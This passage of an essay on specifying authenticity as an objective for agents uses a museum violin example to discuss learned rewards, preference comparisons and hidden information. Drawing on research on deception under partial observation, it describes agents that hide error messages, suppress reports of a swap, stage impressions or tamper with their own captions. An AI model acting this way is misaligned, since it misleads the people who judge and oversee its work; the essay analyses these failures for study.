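A recurrent network learns the reward $R$ and the update rule $\delta$ from total scores alone. In one of the five tasks, a treasure has value only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. Early and colleagues report that their networks can reconstruct the hidden information and the rewards accurately. Agents trained with these networks did as well as agents with access to the true values, and sometimes better.

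Two numbers were enough to represent the hidden information in every task, and a program produced the scores because experiments with people are costly. The results therefore show that a network can recover a simple historical rule from consistent scores. People's scores may be less consistent, and $h$ can reflect the judge's psychology as well as facts about the world. If judges watch a film of the violin's history and give too much weight to the final scene, the network will learn that bias as part of the violin's value.

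Another common method asks people which of two histories they prefer. Researchers usually assume that a person chooses history $\xi$ over $\xi'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G(\xi) - G(\xi'))}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If $\beta$ times the difference in value is 2, people choose the better history 88% of the time, and about 7 comparisons are enough to put the expected result two standard errors away from an even split. If the product is 0.1, they choose it 52.5% of the time, and the same test takes about 1,600 comparisons. A small detail of provenance may well be of the second kind, and a violin has many such details.

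No number of comparisons is enough if the judges can't tell what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a judge sees only observations $o$, forms a belief $B$ about the history behind them, and scores the expected value. If each history produces one fixed set of observations $o(\xi)$, standard training learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B\big(\xi' \mid o(\xi)\big)\, G(\xi')$$

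up to a constant. Take the museum's signed document, worth 100 if the original is in the case and 0 if the replica is. The film looks the same after "keep" as after "swap". If the judges are 90% sure that they are looking at the original, they score both histories at 90, and the agent again swaps for any small gain.

Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training leads to a worse policy than the best one, the policy makes its results look better than they are, gives up real value to make a good impression, or does both. In their example, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed software installation, and users take the lack of errors as a good sign. The museum agent could similarly gain by suppressing a report of a swap. It could also spend 5 on a ceremony that raises the judges' confidence from 90% to 99%, which is a net gain of 4 under the learned objective but leaves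 the museum 5 worse off.

A designer who knows what the judges believe can try to correct for those beliefs. Let $x$ be the value of the original and $y$ the value of the replica, with an empty case worth 0. From the scores, the designer can infer only that $0.9x + 0.1y = 90$. The intended values of 100 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 90 and 90, or 0 and 900. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. They show that it vanishes in some settings but is large enough in others to permit arbitrarily bad policies.

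Someone therefore has to tell the judges the history, for example with a caption saying the agent swapped the sheet on the first day. A judge who knew exactly how the agent behaves could also work out the right score without watching the film. Either way, someone must establish what happened before the judges can help, and the agent needs the same information when it acts. Whoever writes the captions acts as a labelling function, and an agent that writes its own captions can tamper with them.

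### Four demands of authenticity

Authenticity raises four problems that these experiments hardly tested: new kinds of event can become relevant, many relevant facts are matters of degree, people change or dispute the criteria, and a fact can become important after its record is gone. The table shows what each mechanism would need.

| Mechanism | New kinds of event | Degrees | Changed or disputed criteria | Relevance discovered late |
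|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite reward machine | New events and transitions | A state for each level | A new machine | A state that happened to record the fact |
| Provenance record with numbers | A new field | A scale for each field | A new value function | A field that already existed |
| Objective learned from judgements | New judgements | Enough judgements along the scale | New judgements, sorted by judge | Stored histories that include the fact |
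| Language model that reads a raw log | A log entry | An instruction about the scale | A new instruction | A log that survives |

No designer could list in advance every event that might make a violin significant, such as surviving a shipwreck or having a concerto written for it. But a language model could read the log and answer a general question, such as whether anything has happened that music lovers would care about. Some evidence supports this approach. The language model that Parac, Ardon and colleagues used proposed all the events the tasks needed in every run. However, it could read descriptions of the tasks first, and nobody has a complete description of what can make a violin significant.

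Asking the model such a general question also has a drawback. If the event is "something significant happened", the model's opinion becomes the objective, and the theorems about reward machines guarantee only that the agent's best policy follows that opinion. This needn't rule the method out, since museums already rely on curators whose judgement nobody has formalised. But the museum has to test the model's judgement directly, for example by comparing it with curators' verdicts on unfamiliar histories.

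Formal methods handle degrees of authenticity better than they handle its other demands. The violin's formula needs no sharp line between light and heavy restoration, and its exact slope often doesn't affect the choice. If later fame is ignored, counting material by weight or by sound leads to different choices only when the alternative is worth between 78.8 and 85.5.

The methods for noisy labels are less suitable, because they assume that every label is either true or false and that the agent doesn't know which. A borderline restoration may have no true label, in which case nobody can measure the labeller's error rate. Suppose an intact violin is worth 100 and a ruined one 0, and the agent can save either the violin or a painting worth 40. If the violin has a 50% chance of being ruined, an inspection raises the expected result from 50 to 70. If everyone agrees that the violin is half restored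 and worth 50, an inspection is worth nothing. An agent that records "0.5" in both cases may give up as much as 20 in value for an inspection that provides no information, so the record needs separate entries for degree and probability.

**Changed or disputed criteria.** A museum can prepare for change by storing facts separately from the function that values them. If the student falls into disgrace, the curators lower her $F_p(t)$ and leave her ten minutes in the record. A language model could draft the new machine from a one-sentence description, but it can't settle whether the curators were right to change the criterion, or whose view should prevail when they disagree.

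Learning from comparisons can completely hide a disagreement between judges. Suppose half the judges want the violin restored so that musicians can play it, and the other half want it left alone. If each judge chooses their preferred option 95% of the time, each option wins half the comparisons, as it would if no judge had a preference. The learned objective values the two options equally, so a one-cent difference in cost would decide whether the agent restores the violin. Lang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming a single judge with fixed values. Recording who made each choice would reveal the two camps, but the museum would still have to decide between them.

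A record can omit what later matters most. A machine with the event "a famous person plays the violin" would have ignored the student's visit in 1970, while a log of names would have let the museum find her later. Parac, Ardon and colleagues similarly reuse one stored set of images to train agents for several tasks, each with its own rewards.

Even a large archive has gaps. For the robot scenes, their model labelled every tenth image and they filled in the labels between. That is reasonable for a drawer that stays open for a while, but a log that samples a shop once a day would probably miss a ten-minute visit. In 1970, the shop also had no reason to write down an unknown student's name. A language model might find the visit mentioned in a letter or a diary. Without such a document, it can only estimate how often students tried the shop's violins, and that estimate is the same for the violin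 she played as for the one hanging next to it.
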